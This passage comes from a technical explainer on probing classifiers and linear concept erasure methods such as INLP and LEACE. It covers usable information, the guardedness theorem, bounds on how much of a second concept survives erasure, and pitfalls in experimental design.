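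Some probes outperform classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to classify what a request demands of a system along three axes, including its effect on the outside world. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got all three axes right 60.5% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-only classifiers. The probes must therefore have used information that those classifiers could not extract from the wording.

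Researchers can also hold out whole categories of input. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed language models for properties such as whether a person in a story had acted intentionally. They used eight types of scenario and tested each probe on a type left out of its training data. A probe that relies on the details of one scenario should fail this test, but one that relies on a cue common to all eight would pass.

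### How powerful should a probe be?

A probe can beat a classifier that sees the whole text, even though the network computes its representation from that text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that computation cannot add information in the standard sense, so BERT's vectors contain no more information about grammar than the original sentence does.

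They proposed that a probe should estimate the mutual information between a representation R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average log loss is never lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe, however complex. They called it a "false dichotomy" to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

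In their own experiments, they compared BERT with a control that kept only the identity of each word. BERT gave higher estimates for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, its estimates were higher in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%.

The case for simple probes is that a probe may extract information from a representation even if the network did not work it out. Hewitt's post compares the network to a camera. People can train a classifier on photographs, but this doesn't mean the camera learned to classify objects. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction in information-theoretic terms. They also showed that the two camps' controls, random tags and word identity, have the same error apart from irrelevant terms, and usually lead to the same choice of probe.

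Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer what looks like the best way out of the dispute. They define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The *usable information* that X provides about Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), where H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve on Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and is proportional to linear R² if V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise.

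Their example is an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original, though a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the standard sense, but it makes much more of the information usable.

The same thing happens with XOR. In the plain square (A, B), the two coordinates determine whether A and B differ, so they contain one bit of information about it. But no linear predictor has a lower log loss than a constant guess of 50%, so the linearly usable information is zero. A single cut can still get 75% accuracy, so the result depends on the choice of score. If the network adds the product A×B as a third coordinate, the linearly usable information rises to one bit, while the total information stays the same. A linear probe can therefore beat a linear classifier on the raw text because the network has already computed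 useful nonlinear features.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, which measures what a representation adds beyond some other variable. This is useful when a probe may be relying on a proxy. If the proxy is the layout of a prompt, for instance, the conditional version measures how much the representation improves on a prediction from layout alone.

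Measuring usable information still requires choosing a family of probes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) avoids picking a single probe by looking at the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The choice may matter less for comparisons, since Belinkov notes that in several studies complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends.

When measuring entanglement, researchers should choose a probe family that matches the eraser. Linear guardedness implies that no linearly usable information about the erased concept remains, so linear probes are the right tool for checking an eraser such as LEACE and for measuring how much a linear model can still extract about the other concept. Somebody worried about attacks on the hospital's X-ray vectors should instead use the strongest probe an attacker could plausibly train.

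## How does linear erasure work, and what does it leave of the other concept?

A linear eraser deletes one or more directions from a representation. For a concept with two values, deleting one direction is enough if it is the right one. How much of a second concept remains then follows from how strongly its best linear predictor correlates with that of the erased concept.

A small example from *LEACE* is useful for comparing erasers. Let A and B be independent concepts, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose a network stores

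x = (B, A + B)

The four kinds of input lie at (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). Linear probes can read both concepts without error, because B is the first coordinate and A is the second coordinate minus the first.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept. Call its weight vector w.
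2. Remove from every representation its component along w, which leaves x − (w · x)w / (w · w). The probe's score is now the same for every input. (The vectors for which w · x = 0 form the *nullspace* of w, hence the name.)
3. Train a new probe on the edited representations and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class.

The example shows why one round may not be enough. The perfect probe for A has weights (−1, 1). Removing that direction moves the four points onto the diagonal, to (1½, 1½), (½, ½), (−½, −½) and (−1½, −1½). A alternates between +1 and −1 along the diagonal, as it did for the surgeons and nurses on a single line, so a new probe still gets 75%. The second round removes the diagonal, the only direction left, and moves every input to (0, 0). INLP has then destroyed B as well, even though B was independent of A and had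 its own coordinate.

A probe's weights point in the direction that best separates the classes, which may not be the direction in which the class averages differ. In this example, the probe subtracts the first coordinate from the second to cancel B. But inputs where A is +1 average (0, 1) and the others average (0, −1), so the averages differ only in the second coordinate. Deleting that coordinate would have erased A in one step and left B intact.

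On real data, INLP can take dozens of rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, with the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words among their examples. Before erasure, a linear classifier told the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. They proved that each new probe's weights are at right angles to all the earlier ones, so every round for a two-valued concept removes another dimension.

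INLP deletes dimensions faster when a concept has more classes. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of it on BERT to remove information about part of speech, which had 18 classes. This deleted 360 dimensions, yet a probe could still predict part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the difference between the two class averages. The single projection guarded gender about as well as INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours and similarity scores less. Most of INLP's effects came after gender was already linearly guarded.

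### The guardedness theorem

Belrose and colleagues proved why removing the difference in averages is enough. A representation linearly guards a concept exactly when every class has the same average representation:

E[x | class j] = E[x] for every class j

Equal class averages are sufficient to prevent any linear predictor from doing better than a constant, under any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each input's vector with the average of its class cannot raise the predictor's expected loss. If the class averages are equal, every input then has the same vector, so the predictor gives a constant output whose expected loss is no higher than the original.

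Equal averages are also necessary. Take a two-valued concept, and let p be the share of inputs that have it. The best constant predictor under the logistic loss gives every input the probability p. Starting from there, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the probe's weights is

p(E[x] − E[x | concept present])

If the averages differ, this gradient is not zero, and a small step against it gives a linear predictor with a lower loss than any constant predictor.

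The theorem can also be stated in terms of covariance. The covariance between x and an indicator for class j (1 for inputs in the class and 0 for the rest) is the probability of the class times (E[x | class j] − E[x]). So the class averages are equal exactly when the representation has zero covariance with the label.

The theorem is about loss, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues had defined guarding by accuracy, which is a different requirement. A linear classifier can still predict a guarded concept with above-chance accuracy. For example, XOR in the plain square is linearly guarded, yet a single straight cut is 75% accurate. A linear probe fitted to minimise the logistic loss will not find such a cut. As He and colleagues note, the probe gives every input in the data used to fit the eraser the same score, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5.

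The theorem also implies that an affine eraser r(x) = Mx + b guards the concept exactly when Mv = 0, where v is the difference between the two class averages. This is because the erased averages differ by Mv. The condition doesn't constrain what M does to other directions, so replacing every vector with zeros satisfies it. Two older methods, mean projection and spectral attribute removal (SAL), also satisfy it, since for a two-valued concept both remove the component along v.

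### Whiten, project, unwhiten

LEACE is the affine eraser that satisfies this condition with the smallest average squared change to the representation. Let μ be the average of x and Σ its covariance matrix, and let W = Σ^(−1/2). (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) LEACE has three steps:

1. *Whiten.* Subtract μ and multiply by W. The data now have variance 1 in every direction, and different coordinates are uncorrelated.
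2. *Project.* Find the directions in which the whitened data covary with the label, and remove the component along them with an ordinary right-angled projection.
3. *Unwhiten.* Multiply by W⁻¹ and add μ back, which returns the data to the original coordinates.

Together, these steps amount to

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions found in the second step. There is one such direction for a two-valued concept and at most k − 1 for a concept with k classes. Erasing the 18 parts of speech from BERT therefore cost 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP.

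In the example, LEACE turns (B, A + B) into (B, B), while mean projection turns it into (B, 0). Both erase A and preserve B perfectly. The mean squared change is 1 for LEACE, 2 for mean projection and 3 for INLP's two rounds. LEACE changes less than mean projection because it uses the first coordinate to restore the part of the second that is unrelated to A.

LEACE is an *oblique* projection, meaning that it does not generally move points at right angles to the surface on which they land. In the example, it moves every point vertically onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. Points have to move along v, which is vertical here, because the eraser must delete that direction. The surface is a free choice, and LEACE uses the one that requires the least movement. The projection is right-angled in the whitened space, but unwhitening stretches some directions more than others, which changes the angle.

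The projection is orthogonal in the original space only if v lies along one of the data's principal axes, which is always true when the data are already white. *Steering* changes a generative model's output by editing its internal vectors along a concept's direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that for centred, whitened data, steering that deletes this direction is the same as LEACE.

A disadvantage of oblique projections is that they can lengthen vectors. In *Hidden not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) consider a linear map that deletes one concept's direction and leaves another's unchanged. If the cosine of the angle between the directions is s, the map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − s²), which is 2.3 when s is 0.9 and 7.1 when s is 0.99. No such map exists if the directions are the same or exactly opposite.

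When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of several language models, this lengthening made the vectors in some of them grow until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing in some of SAL's orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector.

### Does the angle of the projection affect what survives?

The angle makes no difference if a researcher trains a new probe for B after erasing A. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proved that two projections which delete the same directions give a refitted linear model identical predictions, as long as the fit has no regularisation and a unique solution. The predictions match because an invertible linear map turns one erased version into the other. In the example, (B, B) and (B, 0) contain the same information, so a new probe can read B from either.

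The angle does matter if the probe is regularised or if whatever uses the representation stays frozen, as the rest of a language model usually does. Holstege and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Llama 2 7B with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured how the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word depended on two scores for each profession, one for the stereotype and one for factual gender, which separates "waiter" from "waitress". The table shows how much a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds, before and after they erased the stereotype score.

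| Eraser | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three erasers delete the same direction. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLICE, an oblique projection that also preserves the representation's covariance with a second label, here the factual score. Each eraser reduced the stereotype's influence by about the same amount, but the influence of factual gender ranged from well below its original strength to well above it. A change in a frozen model's output after erasure therefore depends partly on which eraser was used, whereas the accuracy of a refitted, unregularised probe depends only on what the eraser deleted.

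### LEACE as a regression

For a two-valued concept A, LEACE is equivalent to regressing x on the best linear predictor of A and subtracting the explained part from x. This follows from elementary regression.

Let c be the vector of covariances between x and A. The linear predictor of A with the smallest mean squared error is

â = E[A] + cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Its variance is cᵀΣ⁻¹c. Dividing this by the variance of A gives the linear R² of A. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) derives the same formula.

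Now regress x on â. The slope for each coordinate is its covariance with â divided by the variance of â. The covariance of x with â is ΣΣ⁻¹c, which is just c. The regression therefore predicts that x differs from its average by c(â − E[A]) / Var(â), and subtracting this gives

r(x) = x − c(â − E[A]) / Var(â)

This is the LEACE formula. For a single concept, P projects onto the vector Wc, and W⁻¹PW(x − μ) equals c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c), the same quantity. In the example, â is x₂ − x₁ and c is (0, 1), so LEACE subtracts x₂ − x₁ from the second coordinate and gets (x₁, x₁).

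LEACE uses â because the true label isn't available when it edits a new input. If the label is available, subtracting the regression of x on A itself is an even smaller edit, which Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE. For a two-valued concept, Oracle LEACE shifts each class so that its average matches the overall average.

The derivation also works when A is a single numerical label, such as a person's age, if "guarded" means that no linear predictor of A has a lower mean squared error than a constant.

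### How much of B survives

Let b̂ be the best linear predictor of B from x, and R²_B the linear R² of B before erasure. Let ρ be the correlation between â and b̂ across inputs. The linear R² of B after LEACE has erased A is

R²_B (1 − ρ²)

LEACE replaces every linear function of x with its residual after regression on â. This removes the part of the function that â explains, so functions uncorrelated with â don't change. A linear probe on the erased representation can therefore compute exactly those linear functions of x that are uncorrelated with â.

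The best of these for predicting B is the residual from regressing b̂ on â. The error B − b̂ is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, so the best linear probe for B is the one that approximates b̂ most closely. The regression explains a share ρ² of the variance of b̂ and leaves 1 − ρ² in the residual. Since R²_B is the variance of b̂ divided by the variance of B, erasure multiplies R²_B by 1 − ρ².

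No affine eraser that linearly guards A can leave more of B than LEACE does. Any linear function of x has the same covariance with â as with A. A linear probe on a guarded representation can therefore read only linear functions of x that are uncorrelated with â, and LEACE preserves all of these. So if b̂ varies, ρ² measures how entangled A and B are for affine erasers, from 0 (B loses nothing) to 1 (B loses everything).

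The formula is also symmetric. Erasing B leaves A with R²_A (1 − ρ²), so each concept loses the same share of its linear R² when the other is erased. Naowarat and colleagues point out that removing A can spare B while removing B damages A. This is compatible with the formula because the losses in accuracy may still differ, and because the symmetry holds only when each label is a single number or has two values. With 28 professions, for example, LEACE deletes up to 27 directions to erase profession but only one to erase gender.

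A successful probe for B tells a researcher about R²_B and leaves ρ open. For example, take the independent concepts A and B again, and compare two representations:

- If the network stores only the sum A + B, each concept has a linear R² of 0.5. Both predictors are multiples of the same number, so ρ is 1, and erasing A removes B completely.
- If the network stores A and B in separate coordinates and each coordinate has independent noise of variance 1, each concept again has a linear R² of 0.5. But ρ is 0, and erasing A leaves B's R² at 0.5.

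The formula applies at the layer where the eraser acts. Later layers are nonlinear and can rebuild what the eraser removed if other parts of the network still have the information. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent. Within one attention sub-layer, spatial extent was almost as linearly decodable as without erasure. The erasure also lowered the decodability of redshift, by 0.105 at the output of the first block and by 0.054 after the encoder.

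### A limit on ρ when the labels are uncorrelated

High R² for *both* concepts does constrain ρ, if their labels are uncorrelated. Scale A and B to have variance 1 and split each into its linear prediction and an error:

A = â + e_A  
B = b̂ + e_B

The errors are uncorrelated with every linear function of x, including the predictions â and b̂, so the covariance between the labels A and B is the covariance between the predictions plus the covariance between the errors. If the labels are uncorrelated, these two terms sum to zero, so any covariance between the predictions must be matched by an equal and opposite covariance between the errors.

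The errors have variances 1 − R²_A and 1 − R²_B, and the covariance of two variables is never larger than the product of their standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations of â and b̂ gives

|ρ| ≤ √[(1 − R²_A)(1 − R²_B) / (R²_A R²_B)]

The right-hand side is below 1 only when R²_A + R²_B is greater than 1. Otherwise the limit is uninformative, since no correlation can exceed 1 anyway. Substituting the limit into the survival formula shows that the linear R² left for B is at least

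(R²_A + R²_B − 1) / R²_A

whenever this is positive.

Suppose both concepts have a linear R² of 0.9. The limit on |ρ| is then 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Its square is 0.012, so B keeps at least 0.9 × (1 − 0.012), or 0.889. The guarantee weakens quickly at lower values:

| Linear R² of each concept | Largest possible size of ρ | Smallest R² left for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
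| 0.7 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Strong linear decoding of both concepts on balanced data is therefore evidence against linear entanglement, though people sometimes infer the opposite. If two uncorrelated labels have to share a single direction, their linear R² values cannot add up to more than 1, so they can't both be high. For the surgeons and nurses at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the values are 0.8 for profession and 0.2 for gender, which add up to exactly 1.

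B may also lose as much as the limit allows. In the earlier example with inputs at (6, 4), (6, 0), (5, 1) and (0, 3), the labels were independent and both probes were always right, yet erasing A cut accuracy on B to 75%. The linear R² values there are only 0.551 for A and 0.504 for B, which limits |ρ| to 0.895. The actual |ρ| equals this limit, so B's R² falls to 0.100.

These results hold for the population the inputs are drawn from, and a small sample can make them misleading. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, even two sets of coin-flip labels can both have an R² of 1 in the sample, so the limit would appear to guarantee that they are separable. Calculating R² on held-out data is safer because a fitted predictor is, on average, no better than the best one in the population. Any bias from imperfect fitting therefore makes the limit too cautious.

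The eraser is also estimated from a sample. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that LEACE, SAL and mean projection all delete the difference between the sample averages, which is somewhat different from the true difference, so some of the concept remains in new data.

### Perfect accuracy with a low R²

The limit depends on R², which can be much lower than a probe's accuracy. In the earlier example with a single axis, x is +1 for inputs with A, −1 for inputs with B and 0 for inputs with neither. If each concept is present in 10% of inputs, both probes are always right, but the best linear predictor of A (1 if present, 0 if absent) is 0.1 + 0.5x. It outputs 0.6 when A is present, 0.1 when neither is and −0.4 when B is. Because these predictions differ from the true values of 1 and 0, the linear R² is only 0.556. The best linear predictor of B is 0.1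 − 0.5x, which has the same R². ρ is therefore −1, and erasing either concept also erases the other.

At first sight this violates the limit, which would be 0.8 for two values of 0.556. But A and B never occur together, so their labels have a correlation of −1/9. When the labels have a correlation of *r*, the same derivation gives

|ρ| ≤ [|r| + √((1 − R²_A)(1 − R²_B))] / √(R²_A R²_B)

For the single axis, this is (0.111 + 0.444) / 0.556, which is 1. The limit therefore allows any amount of entanglement, even though both probes are perfect. To use the limit, a researcher has to report linear R² and the label correlation as well as accuracy.

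Correlation between the labels can also cause erasure of A to lower B's linear R², however the network stores the two concepts. If both concepts have a linear R² of 1, the predictions equal the labels and ρ equals *r*. In that case, if two balanced labels agree on 90% of inputs, their correlation is 0.8 and erasing A removes 64% of B's linear R², even if the network stores the concepts in separate coordinates.

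Samanta and colleagues tested erasure on a shared axis in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They placed A and B in opposite directions and made each feature present 10% of the time, independently of the others. Across 30 networks, LEACE reduced the average AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502. It also raised the mean squared error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044, slightly worse than the error of roughly 0.041 from always outputting zero for A.

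## When does surviving accuracy give a lower bound on disentanglement?

After Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the BERT vectors, their existing profession classifier scored 77.3%, down from 79.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, it scored 78.1%. A better eraser or probe might have raised the accuracy further. But if the erasure fully removed gender, profession can be predicted with at least 78.1% accuracy without it.

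The quantity behind this reasoning is the best score for B that any eraser of a stated class can leave while A's leakage stays under a stated limit ε:

D(ε) = the highest score for B over all erasers in the class whose leakage of A is at most ε

The higher D(ε) is, the less entangled B is with A. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) poses a similar problem in terms of mutual information, but its eraser should keep as much information as possible about the whole representation rather than about B. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) instead set equal limits on the damage to other concepts and compare how much different erasers leak.

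Nobody can try every eraser, but testing one that meets the limit gives an achievable score, and D(ε) can't be lower than that. A high score from a single eraser therefore shows that D(ε) is high, but a low score proves much less. For example, two rounds of INLP on the representation (B, A + B) destroy B, although deleting the second coordinate would have removed A and left B intact, so the lower bound from INLP is true but useless. Better erasers raise the bound, and existing erasers can often be improved. Avitan and colleagues applied their own eraser after INLP, LEACE and a nonlinear method, and consistently reduced leakage with little further harm to other concepts.

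The bound also has sampling error. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 test inputs has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A researcher who tries many erasers should choose among them using data outside the test set, because the best of twenty scores on one test set is probably higher than the true accuracy with that eraser.

Several things can make the bound false or meaningless, and most of them make two concepts look more separable than they are.

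### Fresh probes and three sets of data

Suppose an "eraser" just rotates the square, so that (A, B) becomes (−B, A). This removes nothing, and new probes for A and B would both score 100%. But the old probe for A now outputs −B and is right half the time, so using it to test the erasure would make A and B look perfectly disentangled. Researchers therefore have to train a new probe for A after the edit. Avitan and colleagues also do this during erasure, retraining a nonlinear probe from scratch every eight rounds, because a new probe can find information about the concept that the last one missed.

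The new probe also needs new data because, as He and colleagues note, a fitted linear probe is always at chance on the data used to fit LEACE. Naowarat and colleagues divide the data into three parts:

1. The *space-train* set is for fitting the eraser.
2. The *probe-train* set is for training new probes for A and B on the erased vectors.
3. The *test* set is for scoring those probes.

The eraser and the probe need separate training sets, both distinct from the test set. If they share training data, the probe learns to output a constant and scores at chance on the test set, even if the erased test vectors still differ by class.

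A rough calculation shows how much of a concept can survive when an eraser is fitted to limited data. Suppose two equally common classes have averages one standard deviation apart in 768 dimensions, with independent noise of variance 1 in every direction. The best linear probe is then 69% accurate. A researcher estimates each average from 1,000 inputs and deletes the direction of the difference between the estimates, as LEACE and mean projection do. Small errors in all 768 directions give the estimated difference a total error of length √(768 × 2/1,000), or about 1.24, which is longer than the true difference. About 78% of the true difference survives the deletion, and a new probe trained on plenty of new data reaches 65%, although a probe fitted and tested on the eraser's own data would be at chance. If the researcher had estimated each average from 100,000 inputs, the new probe would reach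 only about 52%.

Letting the eraser use the test data causes the opposite error. Suppose the eraser equalises the class averages over the probe's training inputs and the test inputs combined. The class with the higher average among the training inputs then has the lower average among the test inputs, so the probe tends to misclassify the test inputs. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* describes a related below-chance bias from regressing out a confound. Refitting the regression in every fold of cross-validation removed the bias.

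For a concept like speaker identity, new data should also include new values of the concept, in this case new speakers. Naowarat and colleagues fitted their erasers to one group of 40 speakers and tested them on another, where even LEACE leaked substantial speaker information.

### Probes of equal strength

The probes for B must be no stronger than the ones the eraser guards A against. Take the earlier network that stores two independent concepts and their product, (P, Q, P×Q), and let A and B both be the product. Deleting the third coordinate guards A against linear probes, but a nonlinear probe can multiply the first two coordinates and predict B perfectly. If we treated that accuracy as a lower bound on disentanglement, we would wrongly conclude that the concept is fully disentangled from itself.

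A weaker probe for B still gives a valid lower bound because its score is achievable, but the bound may be lower than necessary.

### Erasers that use the label

The eraser should take only x as input. Oracle LEACE, which EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, described in a blog post, also uses the true label. For a two-valued concept coded as 1 or 0, it computes

r(x, A) = x + (p − A)δ

where p is the share of inputs with A = 1 and δ is the average of x for those inputs minus its average for the others. If the classes are equally common, every input moves half of δ towards the other class.

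This can make B readable when the network did not encode it separately. One example is the earlier network that stores only the sum of two independent concepts, each +1 or −1. A probe on the sum predicts B with 75% accuracy. The sum has a mean of 1 when A is +1 and −1 when A is −1, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 1 in the first case and adds 1 in the second. This leaves exactly B, which a new probe predicts with 100% accuracy. But the sum is symmetric in A and B, so any eraser that takes only x and linearly guards A also linearly guards B. Oracle LEACE is an exception only because it is also given the label for A, which comes from outside the representation.

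EleutherAI also warns that Oracle LEACE can add nonlinear information about A. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on its output often predicted the erased concept better than networks trained on the original data.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) studied the same operation, which they called "confound regression", in *Confound-leakage*. In one test, they used financial and socioeconomic data to predict whether a bank's customers would subscribe to a term deposit. They regressed the answer itself out of every feature, which should have made prediction harder. Instead, a small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled the features before the regression, leaving nothing to predict from, the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.99.

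A yes-or-no feature shows one cause. Suppose 30% of subscribers and 31% of other customers own a house (invented figures). Subtracting each group's average turns "yes" into 0.70 for subscribers and 0.69 for the others, and "no" into −0.30 and −0.31. The group averages are now equal, so a linear probe learns nothing from this feature. But each value occurs in only one group, so a decision tree can tell the groups apart.

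LEACE can't leak in this way because its output depends only on x, and processing x cannot add information about A. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* derives the smallest edit that linearly guards A when the eraser may be any function of x. This edit needs no labels on new inputs, but it requires a good estimate of A's expected value for each x, which is difficult in high dimensions. Quadratic erasers may carry a similar risk. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that all its quadratic methods backfired, while LEACE was reliable.

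### Erasers that compute B

A powerful eraser can also compute B. In the plain square (P, Q), an eraser that outputs the product P×Q removes all information about P and makes the XOR of P and Q linearly separable, which it was not before. The network encoded only P and Q, and the eraser multiplied them, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the final scores that the network encoded the XOR separately from P.

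Affine erasers can't make B easier for a linear probe to read, because a linear probe applied after an affine edit still computes a linear function of x, which a probe on the unedited representation could also have computed. The risk is greatest with nonlinear erasers trained on B's labels. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), for example, describes an eraser with a supervised version that uses the labels of the task to be preserved. B's score after this kind of erasure is still a valid lower bound for that class of erasers, but part of it may reflect what the eraser learned to compute. It is safer to withhold B's labels from the eraser and to check whether B's score has risen above its value on the unedited representation, which would mean that the eraser has made B easier to read.

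### Two comparisons

Researchers also need A's score on the unedited representation. If A was never decodable, every eraser passes the leakage test and B survives trivially.

Another useful comparison is to remove random directions. *LEACE* (Belrose et al.) used random subspaces with as many dimensions as the one erased for the concept. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, deleting a random direction will rarely hurt accuracy on B, so B's survival is informative only if A has disappeared. A random deletion should also leave A's score almost unchanged. If it makes A's score fall to chance, the probe is probably too weak or has too little training data.

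### Correlated labels

Correlation between the labels loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. In the earlier example of two balanced labels that agree on 90% of inputs, LEACE lowers B's linear R² from 1 to 0.36 even if the network stores A and B in separate coordinates. The bound still holds because an R² of 0.36 is achievable.

The loss depends on the score used. LEACE turns (A, B) into (0, B − 0.8A). The second coordinate is 0.2 or 1.8 when B is +1 and −0.2 or −1.8 when B is −1, so a threshold at zero still classifies B perfectly.

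D(ε) also depends on how the researcher defines leakage. Among inputs where B is +1, the value 0.2 means that A is +1 and 1.8 means that it is −1. A is linearly guarded overall but perfectly readable within each group. He and colleagues proved that when two binary labels correlate, A can't be linearly guarded both overall and within each value of B if any linear signal for B remains. Their eraser, TC-LEACE, guards A only within the groups. In this example it would delete the first coordinate and keep B whole, so A could still be predicted from B alone with 90% accuracy. On chest X-rays, LEACE made linear models less accurate at predicting the diagnosis, and TC-LEACE recovered most of that loss. D(ε) is therefore higher if the limit on leakage allows whatever B's label already reveals about A.

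The bound does fail if the eraser accidentally leaves some information about A. Suppose the network stores only A, the labels again agree on 90% of inputs, and a poor eraser leaves A readable with 80% accuracy. A probe can then predict B with 74% accuracy (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) using only what remains of A.

This shows up on a test set with uncorrelated labels, because a trace of A no longer helps to predict B. Holstege and colleagues built such a test set from the biographies. They varied how strongly being a professor correlated with gender in the training data but removed the correlation from the test data. As the training correlation grew, LEACE and SAL removed more of the information about profession.

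### How loose the bound can be

Even with a perfect experiment, a bound from affine erasers can be far below what other erasers achieve. In the earlier single-axis example, if each concept is present in 10% of inputs, always guessing "B is absent" is 90% accurate.

| Eraser | Output for A, neither, B | What remains of A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, −1 | Everything | 100% |
| Any affine eraser that guards A | One point for all inputs | Nothing | 90% |
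| Free Form LEACE | 0, 0.11, −0.89 | Nothing for a fitted linear probe, everything for a nonlinear one | 100% |
| min(x, 0) | 0, 0, −1 | Only that A is absent when B is present | 100% |

The map min(x, 0) replaces positive numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It merges the inputs that have A with the inputs that have neither concept, so no classifier can distinguish them. The only remaining information about A is that an input with B can't also have A. This gives an AUROC of 0.556 for A, which equals the upper limit He and colleagues derived for guessing one label from the other. An affine eraser could not use the same allowance, because any nonzero multiple of x leaves A linearly separable.

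A small random change to the eraser removes even this clue. Suppose the eraser sends one in nine of the inputs with A, chosen at random, to −1 instead of 0. The value −1 is then equally common with and without A, so no predictor can learn anything about A. A probe for B misclassifies these inputs as B, which lowers its accuracy only to 98.9%. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that an eraser which removes all information about A can keep at most H(X | A), the uncertainty about the representation that remains once A is known. Here that limit is 0.45 bits, out of the original 0.92, and the randomised eraser reaches it.

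So A and B are as entangled as possible for affine erasers and almost completely separable for more general ones. However, min(x, 0) raises B's linear R² from 0.556 to 1, so it makes B's encoding exactly linear as well as preserving it. B was already linearly separable, though, so the map did not have to compute it from anything else.

### When the bound is exact

Testing LEACE alone gives D(ε) itself when the erasers are affine and must linearly guard A exactly, and the researcher fits new linear probes without regularisation. Under these conditions, LEACE leaves as much of B as any eraser in the class can. The regression argument in the previous section proves this for linear R², and a geometric proof extends it to accuracy, AUROC and any other score that depends only on the probe's outputs.

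Let v again be the difference between A's two class averages, so that Mv = 0 for any affine eraser Mx + b that linearly guards A. A linear probe with weights w on the eraser's output computes

w · (Mx + b) = u · x + a constant, where u = Mᵀw

and u · v = w · (Mv) = 0. Every linear probe on every guarded representation is therefore equivalent to a probe on the original x whose weights are at right angles to v.

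LEACE changes x only by subtracting a multiple of v. If u is orthogonal to v, the subtraction doesn't change u · x, so a probe with weights u gives the same output before and after LEACE. Any prediction of B that is possible after another affine eraser is therefore also possible after LEACE.

For linear R², D(0) is therefore exactly R²_B(1 − ρ²). Mean projection and SAL do equally well because they also remove only v. The same proof works for a concept with more than two classes, with all the differences between class averages in place of v.

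Regularisation breaks the result because it penalises large weights. An eraser that applies LEACE and then multiplies the representation by ten keeps the same information as LEACE alone, but a probe can get the same outputs from weights a tenth of the size. With a penalty on weights, that probe may score higher on B than one trained without the scaling.

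## If erasing one concept damages the other, what does that show?

When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the BERT vectors, accuracy on profession fell by two percentage points. Accuracy may have fallen because BERT stores gender and profession in shared directions, because the eraser deleted more than necessary, or because the labels correlate (most of the surgeons in the data are men). Only the first explanation is about how the network arranges the two concepts, so a researcher has to rule out the other two before attributing the drop to shared directions.

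### Erasers that delete too much

INLP can destroy a concept that has its own coordinate, as it did with the representation (B, A + B). *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) traces this to the probe that INLP trains in each round.

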